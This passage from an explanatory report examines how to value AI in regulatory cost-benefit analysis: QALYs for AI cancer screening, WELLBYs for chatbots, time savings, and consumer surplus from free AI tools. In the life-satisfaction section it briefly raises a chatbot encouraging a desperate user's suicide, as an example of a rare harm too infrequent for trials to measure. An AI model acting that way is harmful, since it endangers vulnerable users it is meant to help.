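*Q* is the quality weight and *S* the years of survival, with subscript 0 for the old treatment and 1 for the new one. The equal-value measure keeps the term for better quality, but in the term for extra years it replaces *Q*₁ with the average weight of the general population, about 0.85. Four extra years then count as 3.4 for every patient, whereas a patient with a weight of 0.5 would gain 2 QALYs under the standard calculation.

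The measure ignores quality of life during the added years. A drug that gives a patient four more years at 0.5 scores the same as one that gives her four more years at 0.8, though she would surely prefer the second. PIPC, a patient advocacy group that also opposes QALYs, cites research showing that the method can produce logical inconsistencies. Another alternative, health years in total, counts survival and quality separately and then adds them, so that neither reduces the other. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (2024) objects that neither measure has a clear basis in economic theory, and examines a third approach that values health gains more highly for sicker people. American analysts have not settled on a replacement. The most useful course for an RIA is probably to show the result with and without equal weights for added years, so that officials can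 see whether the choice matters.

### Breast screening with fewer radiologists

In the NHS breast screening programme, two specialists normally read each mammogram, but there are too few specialists. In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) estimated the effects of AI taking over some or all of this work. They used evidence from a large prospective trial, which follows patients from the start instead of testing software on old scans. Their discrete-event simulation takes imaginary women one by one through events such as screening, diagnosis, treatment and death, and adds up each woman's costs and QALYs.

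| Change from two human readers | QALYs per woman invited | Lifetime cost per woman invited |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader | +0.00019 | −£31.07 |
| AI replaces both readers | +0.00009 | −£159.55 |

A third option, two humans plus AI, gained the most QALYs. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, using AI alone was the most cost-effective choice in every run of the simulation. Its health gain of 0.00009 QALYs equals about 47 minutes of full health per woman, averaged over many women who gain nothing and a few who may gain years. For every 100,000 women invited, the programme gains 9 QALYs and saves £16 million. At £20,000 each, those QALYs are worth £180,000, so nearly all the benefit comes from cost savings.

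The conclusion would therefore hold even if the health estimate contained a large error. AI alone would have to reduce health by an average of 0.008 QALYs per woman, about three days of full health, to cancel the saving. If each missed cancer meant a loss of five QALYs, that would take about 16 more missed cancers for every 10,000 women invited.

The estimate still depends on what happens outside the trial. To estimate lifetime QALYs from scan readings, an analyst has to assume how much earlier treatment lengthens life and how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. She also has to assume that the software will work as well on other hospitals' machines and patients as it did in the trial, and will keep doing so for years. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care*, a review from another branch of medicine, warns that economic models of AI may leave out declining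 accuracy, set-up costs and staff training. A British result also may not hold elsewhere. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that AI alone gained the most QALYs but cost more and produced many more false alarms.

Hill and Roadevin's figures can also be used to estimate the cost per QALY of a rule requiring a human to read every scan alongside the AI. Compared with AI alone, the rule would add 0.0001 QALYs and £128 per woman, or roughly £1.3 million per QALY. No threshold or official value used in Britain would justify it on health grounds alone. But the human reader may also notice when the software starts to fail, and some women may want a person to look at their scan. The QALY estimate includes the benefit of early warning only if the model includes such failures, and it omits the preference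 for a human reader altogether. A regulator who relied on the £1.3 million figure alone would give both benefits no value.

The higher NICE threshold does not yet apply to AI tools like this one unless they go through a technology appraisal. NICE is waiting for the government to decide whether the threshold will also apply to the separate programme for medical devices and digital products. The decision matters little for a tool that saves money, but it could matter for AI that improves health at extra cost, such as a monitoring system that needs more nurses to respond to its alerts.

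### Life satisfaction and chatbots

The EQ-5D covers anxiety and depression but not loneliness, purpose or enjoyment, which conversations with AI may change most. The WELLBY covers these by measuring satisfaction with life as a whole. Survey respondents rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is a one-point change for one person for one year. If 10,000 people each gain 0.2 points for six months, the total is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1,000 WELLBYs.

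HM Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices (roughly £17,000 today), with a range from £10,000 to £16,000 in 2019 prices. The low end is derived from the £70,000 value of a QALY. If people in full health typically rate their lives at 8, and regard a rating of 1 as no better than being dead, a QALY equals seven WELLBYs, so each WELLBY is worth £10,000. The high end comes from research on how much extra income it takes to raise life satisfaction by a point. Because the WELLBY value already reflects health, an analyst who counts relief from depression in both QALYs and WELLBYs counts part of it twice.

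Critics doubt that analysts can meaningfully add the ratings together. A rise from 2 to 3 may mean more to a person than a rise from 7 to 8, and two people with the same rating may feel quite differently. People also get used to their circumstances, so a lasting disability may barely lower their ratings. Economists respond with evidence that the ratings predict behaviour. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people who rated their satisfaction with a job, home or partner lower were more likely to leave, and that this likelihood rose fairly steadily with each point lower. That supports treating the points as roughly equal steps, but it does not show that a 6 means the same thing for different people.

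Researchers have found effects from chatbots that could in principle be used in a WELLBY estimate. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, far more than among those who waited. But comparing users with a waiting list favors the chatbot, since some of them would otherwise have found other help. The trial also covered only weeks, and the value of an improvement depends heavily on how long it lasts. A one-point improvement in life satisfaction is worth £1,000 if it lasts four weeks and £13,000 if it lasts a year.

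Ordinary chatbots differ because people use them freely and for many purposes. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had the chatbot, so the trial could not measure the effect of having one.

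These studies measured symptoms or loneliness, not life satisfaction. An analyst could convert symptom or loneliness scores into life satisfaction using surveys that ask about both. A 2020 study for the British government used well-being data to estimate that severe loneliness costs about £9,900 per person per year. But lonely people also tend to be poorer and in worse health, so the conversion may overstate a chatbot's benefit by including the effects of poverty and poor health, which the chatbot doesn't change.

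The harder problem is that an average effect too small for most trials to detect could still matter a great deal. If ten million British users lost 0.02 points each for a year, the loss would be 200,000 WELLBYs, or £2.6 billion in 2019 prices. Life satisfaction varies so much between people, by about two points either side of the average, that a trial would need about 160,000 users and as many non-users to detect such a change reliably. Even that trial would probably be too small to measure rare disasters, such as a desperate user's suicide after encouragement from a chatbot. A trial of ordinary size could support a WELLBY estimate for a therapy chatbot if it asked about life satisfaction for a year and compared users with people in normal care. For general chatbots, the present evidence does not establish even whether the total effect is positive or negative.

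## Pricing the time that AI saves

It is unclear whether chatbots make people happier, but most people who use AI at work say it saves them time. Governments already put a price on time, and they price an hour of paid work higher than an hour of a person's own time.

### Why an hour has two prices

An employer pays for payroll taxes, benefits, office space and administration on top of the wage, so it will hire someone for an hour only if the work is worth at least the total to the business. The US health department therefore values paid time at its full labour cost, and its analysts double the pre-tax wage if they have no better data. Kearsley's example is a lawyer who earns $74.58 an hour, whose time the department would value at $149.16. The median American wage of $24.43 gives a value of $48.86 an hour.

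People aren't paid for the time they spend on their own tax returns, so economists infer the value of that time from the choice between work and leisure. A woman who can choose her hours will keep working until the take-home pay for one more hour is no longer worth the free time she gives up. At that point an hour of free time is worth her after-tax wage. Kearsley takes about 17% off the median wage for tax and gets $20.27, the department's default for an unpaid hour in 2026. Analysts use this figure whether a rule saves people time or takes up more of it. At $20.27 an hour instead of $12, the fishing-licence rule in the first example would have a net benefit of more than $5 million even at a 7% discount rate.

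The argument depends on people being able to choose their hours, and many cannot. A nurse on compulsory overtime may value a free hour at well above her wage, and a man who can't find work may value it at much less. The after-tax wage also doesn't reflect what people were doing with the time. Most people would pay more to avoid an hour of insurance forms than an hour of cooking.

Transport economists have better evidence on the value of time because drivers often choose between a slow free road and a fast toll road. Someone who pays $5 to save fifteen minutes values her time at $20 an hour or more. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) values an hour as a percentage of hourly income. The percentage depends on the purpose, distance and mode of travel, and each percentage has a range for sensitivity tests.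 For local personal trips it is 50% of household income per working hour, with a range of 35% to 60%. Median household income was $83,730 in 2024, or $40.25 for each of 2,080 working hours, so an hour is valued at about $20.13.

That is almost the same as the health department's figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because one department starts from a single worker's wage and the other from the income of a household that may have two earners. Neither measured what people would pay to spend less time at a screen.

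### One hour a week for ten million people

If an AI tool saves ten million people an hour a week at home, they gain 520 million hours a year. At $20.27 an hour, that is worth $10.5 billion. The total moves a good deal when one assumption changes:

| Assumption changed | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| None | $10.5 billion |
| An hour is worth 35% of hourly household income ($14.09) | $7.3 billion |
| An hour is worth 60% of hourly household income ($24.15) | $12.6 billion |
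| The time is paid work ($48.86) | $25.4 billion |
| People save half an hour a week | $5.3 billion |
| A quarter of them would have saved the time anyway with other software | $7.9 billion |

Under all three pessimistic assumptions, the value is $2.7 billion. The number of hours saved matters more than the official ranges for the price of an hour, but no official manual provides that number.

The full $10.5 billion would also rarely be the right figure for an RIA, because few rules remove a tool entirely. A rule that delayed access by three months would cost users up to $2.6 billion. If people would pay for the tool because it saves them time, their consumer surplus already includes the value of that time, so adding the two would count it twice.

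Most savings are also small. Suppose a rule makes a chatbot show a warning that takes ten seconds to read, and ten million people open it 300 times a year. Together they lose 8.3 million hours a year, worth $169 million. Critics of such calculations say that nobody can do anything with ten seconds. Transport economists usually reply that a few seconds occasionally determine whether someone catches a train, and that ignoring small changes would let an agency hide a large cost by splitting it into many small rules. The second point is a convincing reason to use one hourly price for savings of every size. But a researcher still has to check that users actually lose the ten seconds, since someone who reads the warning while the answer loads loses no time.

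### What households did with faster software

The best evidence on time at home comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which uses browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. Comparing households that adopted ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. For example, a man who has just lost his job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT did not cause him to spend that extra time.

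The economists therefore calculated the share of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites whose main functions ChatGPT could largely perform, such as homework help. Households with a high share were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for about 43,000 households, using only the part of adoption that the 2021 browsing predicted, a technique called instrumental variables.

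Adopting ChatGPT raised time on leisure sites by a factor of about 4.5 and leisure's share of browsing by 31 percentage points. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, hardly changed. Browsing just before and after people used ChatGPT was 80% productive, so they mostly weren't using it for fun. Blank and colleagues conclude that it made online chores faster and left more time for games and videos. Using a model of how households divide their time, they estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. A chore that used to take an hour would take 22 to 34 minutes.

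The factor of 4.5 is very imprecise. The margin of error runs from an 11% rise in leisure browsing to an eighteenfold one. The method also magnifies small differences. A household one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing rose by about 4%. The method attributes all of that 4% to the few extra adopters. If families who used homework sites heavily in 2021 took up more games by 2024 for some other reason, such as children finishing school, the method would attribute a greatly magnified version of that change to ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues found that more and less exposed households had similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

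Counting the hours saved is a more basic problem. Recorded productive time did not fall, so the extra leisure online must have come from time the records leave out, which includes phone use and everything people do offline. If chores became faster but people spent as long on them, they must have done more of them. Transport economists see the same pattern when a new road makes trips quicker and people travel more. Their standard solution, the rule of a half, counts the full time saving on old trips and half of it on new ones, because people didn't think the new trips worth making at the old speed.

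Imagine a household that looked up four things a week at 30 minutes each, and now looks up eight at 15 minutes each. It spends two hours either way, so a before-and-after comparison shows no saving. Crediting all eight tasks with 15 minutes gives two hours, which is too much. The rule of a half gives

4 × 15 + ½ × 4 × 15 = 90 minutes

or $30.41 a week at the health department's rate. To apply the rule, the analyst has to know how many tasks people did, which browsing times don't reveal.

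The time saved also depends on whether the answer is right. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* gives the example of a leaking tap, where two minutes with ChatGPT can replace 20 to 30 minutes of plumbing forums and videos. If one answer in ten were wrong and wasted two hours of the user's time, the average loss would be 12 minutes per question, about half of the time saved.

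### What workers say they save

For paid work, the evidence comes mostly from surveys. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. It asked those who had used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Users saved 5.8% of their hours on average, or 1.9 hours a week. Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving was 2.3% of hours in the United States and 1.0% to 1.8% in the European countries.

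Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, have asked American workers the same question every quarter about how much time generative AI saves them. Their estimate rose from 1.41% of all work hours in late 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. Americans work roughly 280 billion hours a year, so 2.17% is about six billion hours, or $300 billion at $48.86 an hour. This probably overstates the gain, because half of the $48.86 covers taxes, benefits and overheads, and overheads such as rent do not fall when a task takes an hour less. At the wage alone, the total is about $150 billion. Any extra output that employers sell will also appear in national income, so an analyst who has already counted economic growth from AI cannot add this sum to it.

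The survey's coding pushes the estimate the other way, because the project's economists count "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 20,275 American workers last summer. They found that 9% said AI saved them eight hours a week or more, and another 24% reported at least one hour. Those answers imply an average of at least 57 minutes a week across all workers, compared with the quarterly estimate of about 50 minutes in a 38-hour week. The samples differ, but capping individual savings at five hours clearly matters when so few people account for most of the time saved.

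Lazer and colleagues found that 8% of workers accounted for half of the hours saved. When they valued each hour by household income, 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value. An agency that valued everyone's time at $20.27 or $48.86 an hour would avoid giving extra weight to the rich, but the benefits would still go mainly to well-paid professionals.

### Self-reports against the clock

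Workers who answer these questions have to guess how their week would have gone without AI. Bick and colleagues defend the answers by comparing them with experiments, in which productivity gains ranged from 5% for taxi drivers using route suggestions to 96% for radiologists, with a mean of 31%. Because people use AI for only part of the week, these gains should be compared with the time saved per hour of AI use. In the seven-country survey that figure was 0.6 hours, about twice the experimental mean. But The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the American quarterly survey AI assisted 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2%, or about 0.35 hours per assisted hour, which is close to the experimental mean. Whether the answers look plausible or inflated therefore depends on how economists measure AI use.

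The experiments may overstate the time AI saves. As Bick and colleagues point out, researchers may choose tasks that suit AI, and experiments that find nothing may go unpublished, a problem also seen in the wage studies behind the VSL. An analyst cannot apply an experiment's result to a whole occupation, because Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI.

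In early 2025 the research group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI. AI tools for programming are much better now, so the 19% figure is out of date. The programmers' misjudgment is more worrying, because people could misjudge a real saving just as badly.

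When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, the programmers did seem to work faster with AI, but many would not submit tasks that they might have to do without it. That probably hid some of the largest savings. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people willing to be timed without it, and analysts may have to rely on surveys alone.

### Where the saved hours go

Scientists report the largest time savings. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT researchers, surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, more than three times the average for AI users in the seven-country survey. The scientists spend some of the saved time checking what AI produces, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

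Checking AI output seems to be a regular part of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists and found that they followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. Survey estimates of time saved are accurate only if respondents subtract the time they spend checking. If a scientist reports saving seven hours but forgets to subtract two hours of checking, she has saved five, and pricing all seven overstates her gain by 40%.

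The scientists mostly put the time back into research, so an analyst should not price it as leisure. Its value depends on what the extra research achieves. About 41% of those surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can't test any more ideas, an hour saved in thinking of them adds little until the laboratory gets more equipment, so the labour cost would overstate the hour's value. The labour cost would understate that value if the hour produced a discovery that other people use for free.

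In ordinary jobs, too, saved time often turns into more work. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more from them since AI became available. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% where only a few people did. Blank and colleagues cite research finding that workers more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure.

Who gains from an hour saved at work depends on what happens to it. If a clerk uses it to process more claims, the employer gets the extra output, and customers may get some of the benefit through competition. If she works from home and goes for a walk, she gains an hour worth about $20 and the employer gains nothing. If the employer dismisses her because four clerks can now do the work of five, it saves her pay, but she loses that income, and her new free time is probably worth less to her than the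 $20.27 an hour the department assumes. An analyst should count each hour once, under whichever of these outcomes is most likely. So far there is little sign that workers are gaining through higher pay. Danish researchers cited by Bick and colleagues found no meaningful effect on earnings up to 2024, even in the occupations AI affects most.

### Hours lost to other people's AI

All these surveys ask people about the AI they use, so they miss the time people lose to AI that others choose to use. A job applicant may spend an evening appealing a rejection made by software, and an editor may have to read fifty machine-written submissions to find one worth printing. The health department's rate for unpaid time applies to the applicant's lost evening as well as to an evening saved.

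A company might put a chatbot in front of its telephone helpline and save a million hours of staff time, worth $48.9 million at $48.86 an hour. If each of its 20 million callers spends six extra minutes with the chatbot before reaching a person or an answer, together they lose two million hours, worth $40.5 million at $20.27 an hour. The benefits then exceed the harms by about $8 million. But DOT values waiting time at about full hourly income instead of half, because people dislike waiting more than riding. If talking to a chatbot feels like waiting, the callers lose about $80 million and the change does more harm than good, though the company's accounts would still show a saving of $48.9 million.

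## The value of free AI tools to the people who use them

Most people who choose to use ChatGPT at home pay nothing for it, so officials cannot tell from sales figures how much consumer surplus these users would lose under a stricter AI rule. Economists have mostly used surveys to estimate it.

### One question and seven prices

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The economists ran the survey on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

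A person who refuses $50 values a month of AI at more than $50, and one who accepts values it at $50 or less. One answer reveals little, but because chance decided who saw which sum, the share of people who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. The economists fitted a logit, a standard formula for yes-or-no answers:

share who accept = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

Here *p* is the sum offered, and the analyst chooses α and β to fit the answers as closely as possible. The median value is the price that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse, from $0 to $500. Someone who values AI at $80 a month refuses every offer below $80, so she adds 80 one-dollar strips to that area, and averaging the strips over everybody gives the mean value. The last step is

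consumer surplus per year = mean value per month × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The paper's text gives the 2025 median as $3.40 in two places and $2.27 in two others. The table's $3.39 is the safer figure, and it is consistent with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reports that the median tripled. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimate, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

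Subscribers who give up AI for a month also save the subscription fee. If they account for that saving when they say how much money they would accept to give it up, the amount is already net of the fee, and an analyst should not subtract the fee again.

The growth between the two surveys is less certain than either total. The economists assumed that 48% of adults used generative AI in July 2025, but their source shows 48% in February 2025 and 55% in August. Using 55% would raise the 2025 surplus to $133 billion and lower the growth to March 2026 from 48% to 29%. The economists also counted only users aged 18 to 64.

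### How much depends on a few people

In March 2026, half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, while 12% refused $500. A national total is the sum of what the tools are worth to each user, so the mean is the right figure to multiply by the number of users. Using the median would give only $16 billion a year. But the mean depends on the answers of very few people.

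The published median and mean imply that β is about 0.41, which is enough to reconstruct the curve. Nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where the economists tested only those two amounts, each on about 270 people. About 33 people, or 12%, refused $500.

The highest price that the analyst counts matters just as much. On the redrawn curve, the totals for March 2026 are:

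| Highest value counted | Mean per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $89 billion |
| $500, as published | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Some people would hold out for more than $500, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative, but the curve cannot show how much more. When β is below 1, the share of people who refuse falls so slowly as the price rises that the mean would be infinite without a cap. The redrawn curve also predicts that about 17% of users would refuse $500, more than the 12% who did, so the published mean may be somewhat too high even with the cap. An agency that uses the $172 billion estimate should show how it changes under other caps.

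The wording of the question may have lowered the estimate. The paper describes an offer to give up "all AI tools", but the questionnaire in its appendix reads "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot". Someone who took that to mean one tool of her choice would accept a small sum, since she could switch to another.

Regular users value AI most. Their median value is $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users, with other characteristics held equal. Income had little effect after accounting for how people use the tools, so the usual worry that valuations give extra weight to the rich is less serious here than for the value of a statistical life (VSL).

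### Hypothetical answers and real money

Nobody in these surveys lost access to AI or received the sum on offer, so a careless answer had no consequences. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared hypothetical choices with experiments in which people had to give up Facebook to get the money. It found that the two broadly agreed, which gives the method some support. That result may not hold for AI tools, which change every few months, because people had already used Facebook for years. Nobody has yet run the same comparison in the 2025 and 2026 surveys of AI tools.

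The closest thing to a test with real money is Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% stopped as agreed, so most people who say they would give up AI for a price will do it. The experiment cannot show what the average user would ask for, because it excluded everyone who wanted more than $40 a week.

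The experiment raises a doubt about what the valuations mean. After two weeks without AI, participants felt slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the gap was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. They met more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. Their working time, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. If participants did not know that going without AI would make them less lonely, the amounts they asked for to give it up did not account for that effect. The effect is small, and a quarter of the one-day group dropped out against 14% of the two-week group, so the experiment needs repeating. But it is better evidence on chatbots and loneliness than the earlier four-week ChatGPT trial, in which everybody had access.

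A third check is what people pay. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million consumers and found that 2.9% of American consumers paid for at least one of the four major AI services in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. That is far below the surveys' mean of $124.50. Part of the gap is the usual difference between willingness to accept (WTA), which the surveys measured, and willingness to pay (WTP). Most of the rest is probably due to free versions. A person who will not pay $20 for the premium plan may still get a great deal of value from the free one, so her refusal shows only that the extra features are worth less than $20 to her.

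The card data also suggest that the survey reached unusually keen users. About 26% of its respondents had a paid subscription, compared with 2.9% of consumers in the card data, or roughly 5% of AI users. The survey counted subscriptions that employers pay for and services outside the big four, which explains some of this fivefold gap but probably not all of it.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is a defensible measure for a rule that would take away something people already have. But if an agency values the loss of a chatbot by WTA and the loss of privacy by willingness to pay (WTP), as agencies usually value harms, the chatbot will look more valuable than the privacy protection even if people care equally about both. The agency should use the same measure for the chatbot and for privacy, or report results under each measure.

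### Products that people use and wish away

All these methods measure what a tool is worth to one person while everybody else keeps it. That is sensible for a calculator or a map, but it can mislead when someone uses a product because other people do.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The choices involved real money. The economists asked what students would need to be paid to switch off their accounts for four weeks, then asked again on the understanding that the other participants at their university would be asked to do the same. Finally they asked what students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants at their university to switch off together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, a policy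 paper for the Brookings Institution, give the average answers:

| Value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To a user, if everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| To a user, if other participants are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| To a user, compared with everyone switching off | −$24 | −$6 |
| To users and non-users together, compared with everyone switching off | −$43 | −$9 |

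The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. These answers are consistent. If a student's well-being is zero when TikTok is not on campus, it is −$24 when everybody uses the app and −$79 when everybody except her does, because she misses the jokes and the plans. She therefore needs $55 to quit alone, although she would be better off if the app had never arrived. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use a product because others use it, though they would rather it did not exist. Among users who preferred a world without the app, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

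For a campus with 1,000 TikTok users, the standard method would count a four-week shutdown as a loss of $55,000. The users' own valuations of the shutdown imply a gain of $24,000. That figure excludes non-users, most of whom would also pay to have TikTok shut down.

The evidence that users lose on average is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where 46% of users put a negative value on the app's presence and the average loss was only $6. The answers are also partly inconsistent. In money terms, 60% of TikTok users would be better off without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, more than the 46% who put a negative value on it. Students may have had different things in mind, since a world without TikTok is a bigger change than four weeks without it on one campus. For comparison, only 5% wanted a world without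 a maps app. Some of the economists have since founded a company that helps groups of people stay off social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the finding.

### Study tools for other people's children

Most uses of a chatbot do not make non-users worse off. If someone plans a week of dinners with one, a neighbour who cooks from a book loses nothing. Harm to non-users is more likely where people are ranked against each other. For example, a chatbot can help a job applicant write a better cover letter, but the applicant loses that advantage once the others have better letters too.

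Three of the economists who studied TikTok have tested this with AI for homework. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents named a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in a hundred participants received either the subscription or a cash bonus, depending on the price they had named, so it was in parents' interest to answer honestly.

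The average price parents would pay rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of extra use by other teenagers, or about $11 (more than 60%) between the lowest case and the highest. Some parents also read that high school students who had used a chatbot to learn did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning when they later took a test without it. This warning changed their average belief about AI's effect on such skills from positive to negative but barely changed the price they would pay. It did increase support for a ban, with 57% of the parents who read it preferring that no student could use AI tools, compared with 44% of the others.

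Parents pay more when other children use AI, and competition between children is a likelier explanation than parents taking AI's popularity as a sign of quality. When the economists told parents in two further experiments that more teenagers used AI, the parents did not rate the product significantly higher or oppose a ban more.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Half of those who started it failed a question about how the payment worked and had to leave, so the results describe only the parents who understood it. No money was at stake in the question about a ban. Like the students, the parents showed individual demand for AI alongside a wish for collective restraint. But nobody has measured what the average parent would pay for AI to disappear from homework, and the amount could be zero.

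The survey questions cannot distinguish a student who values ChatGPT because it explains chemistry well from one who values it because the rest of the class has it, so it is unknown how much of the $172 billion comes from the second motive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their total leaves out effects on other people, which include harms such as the pollution of shared information and falling behind those who use AI.

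### Coordination value

Baker and Sunstein (2024), in *The Coordination Value of Regulation*, argue that American cost-benefit analysis has a general gap here. Agencies value what a rule does by what people would pay for it acting alone, but a rule binds everybody at once. They call the difference coordination value and write it as

*U*(with everyone) = *U*(alone) + *c*(*n*)

where *U* is what a person gains from an action, such as leaving TikTok, and *c* depends on *n*, the number of other people who take the same action. For the average TikTok user, leaving alone is worth −$55 and leaving together is worth $24, so the coordination value is $79. For Instagram it is $53. Baker and Sunstein used figures from an earlier draft of the experiment and got $87 and $57.

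Coordination value can also be negative. A hiker might pay a lot for a road into a wilderness, but much less if it brings everyone else too. An existing valuation may already include part of the coordination value. A union that bargains for safer machines is choosing for all its members, so its price for safety includes some of what they gain from acting together. The pay that one worker gives up to move to a safer job includes less of that gain. This matters for the VSL, which is based on individual moves. People who compete over income may be reluctant to give up pay for safety unless others do too. For this reason, a 2001 estimate by Sunstein and the economist Robert Frank would raise the VSL by as much as 75%, though Viscusi and Kniesner disputed it.

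Circular A-4 contains no instruction for analysts to look for any of this. The 2003 edition does not mention it, and the 2023 edition mentioned only that one person's gain in rank is another's loss.

The argument is strongest where it rests on measured spillovers, as with TikTok. It is weaker where Baker and Sunstein also count people's preference for certain outcomes over probable ones, which they concede regulators may have reason to ignore. They go too far when they present the TikTok figures in a table comparing one individual with the nation. The experiment covered four weeks among students on particular campuses, and a national ban would also affect people who earn their living on TikTok or who watch cooking videos alone. Bursztyn and Handel's team are more careful. They doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense, and prefer rules on the features that make non-users worse off.

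### Rules that change a tool

Few AI rules would remove chatbots for a month. A typical rule might require a warning, an age check or a limit on what the tool does for children. For such rules, the $172 billion is useful mainly as an upper limit, because users can always stop using a tool and so cannot lose more from a change to it than from losing it entirely. If a rule made all AI tools 1% less valuable to their users, the loss would be about $1.8 billion a year on the July 2026 figure. An agency needs to know this percentage for its own rule, and surveys about giving up AI altogether do not measure it.

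Users' losses from a rule also depend on whether it affects one company or all of them. Egan and colleagues find that consumers have much weaker preferences for particular providers than for AI in general, and see the services as increasingly close substitutes. Each provider keeps only 20% to 45% of its paying customers for a year. If a rule drove one chatbot out of a state, most of its users would lose only the difference in value between it and their next choice, plus the trouble of switching. Valuing the loss at $124.50 a month per user would overstate it many times over.

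To value a change directly, an agency could let people try the tool with and without the change. *PRISM-X* (2026) has a workable design. Participants talk to four AI assistants and state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers pick one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid is at least what the service costs to provide gets the subscription at that cost, and everybody else pays nothing. The bid decides whether a person buys but not the price, so she has no reason to bid above or below her true value. If users bid $6.00 a week for an ordinary assistant and $5.40 for the same assistant with a required warning, the warning costs each of them 60 cents a week. For ten million users, that is $312 million a year.

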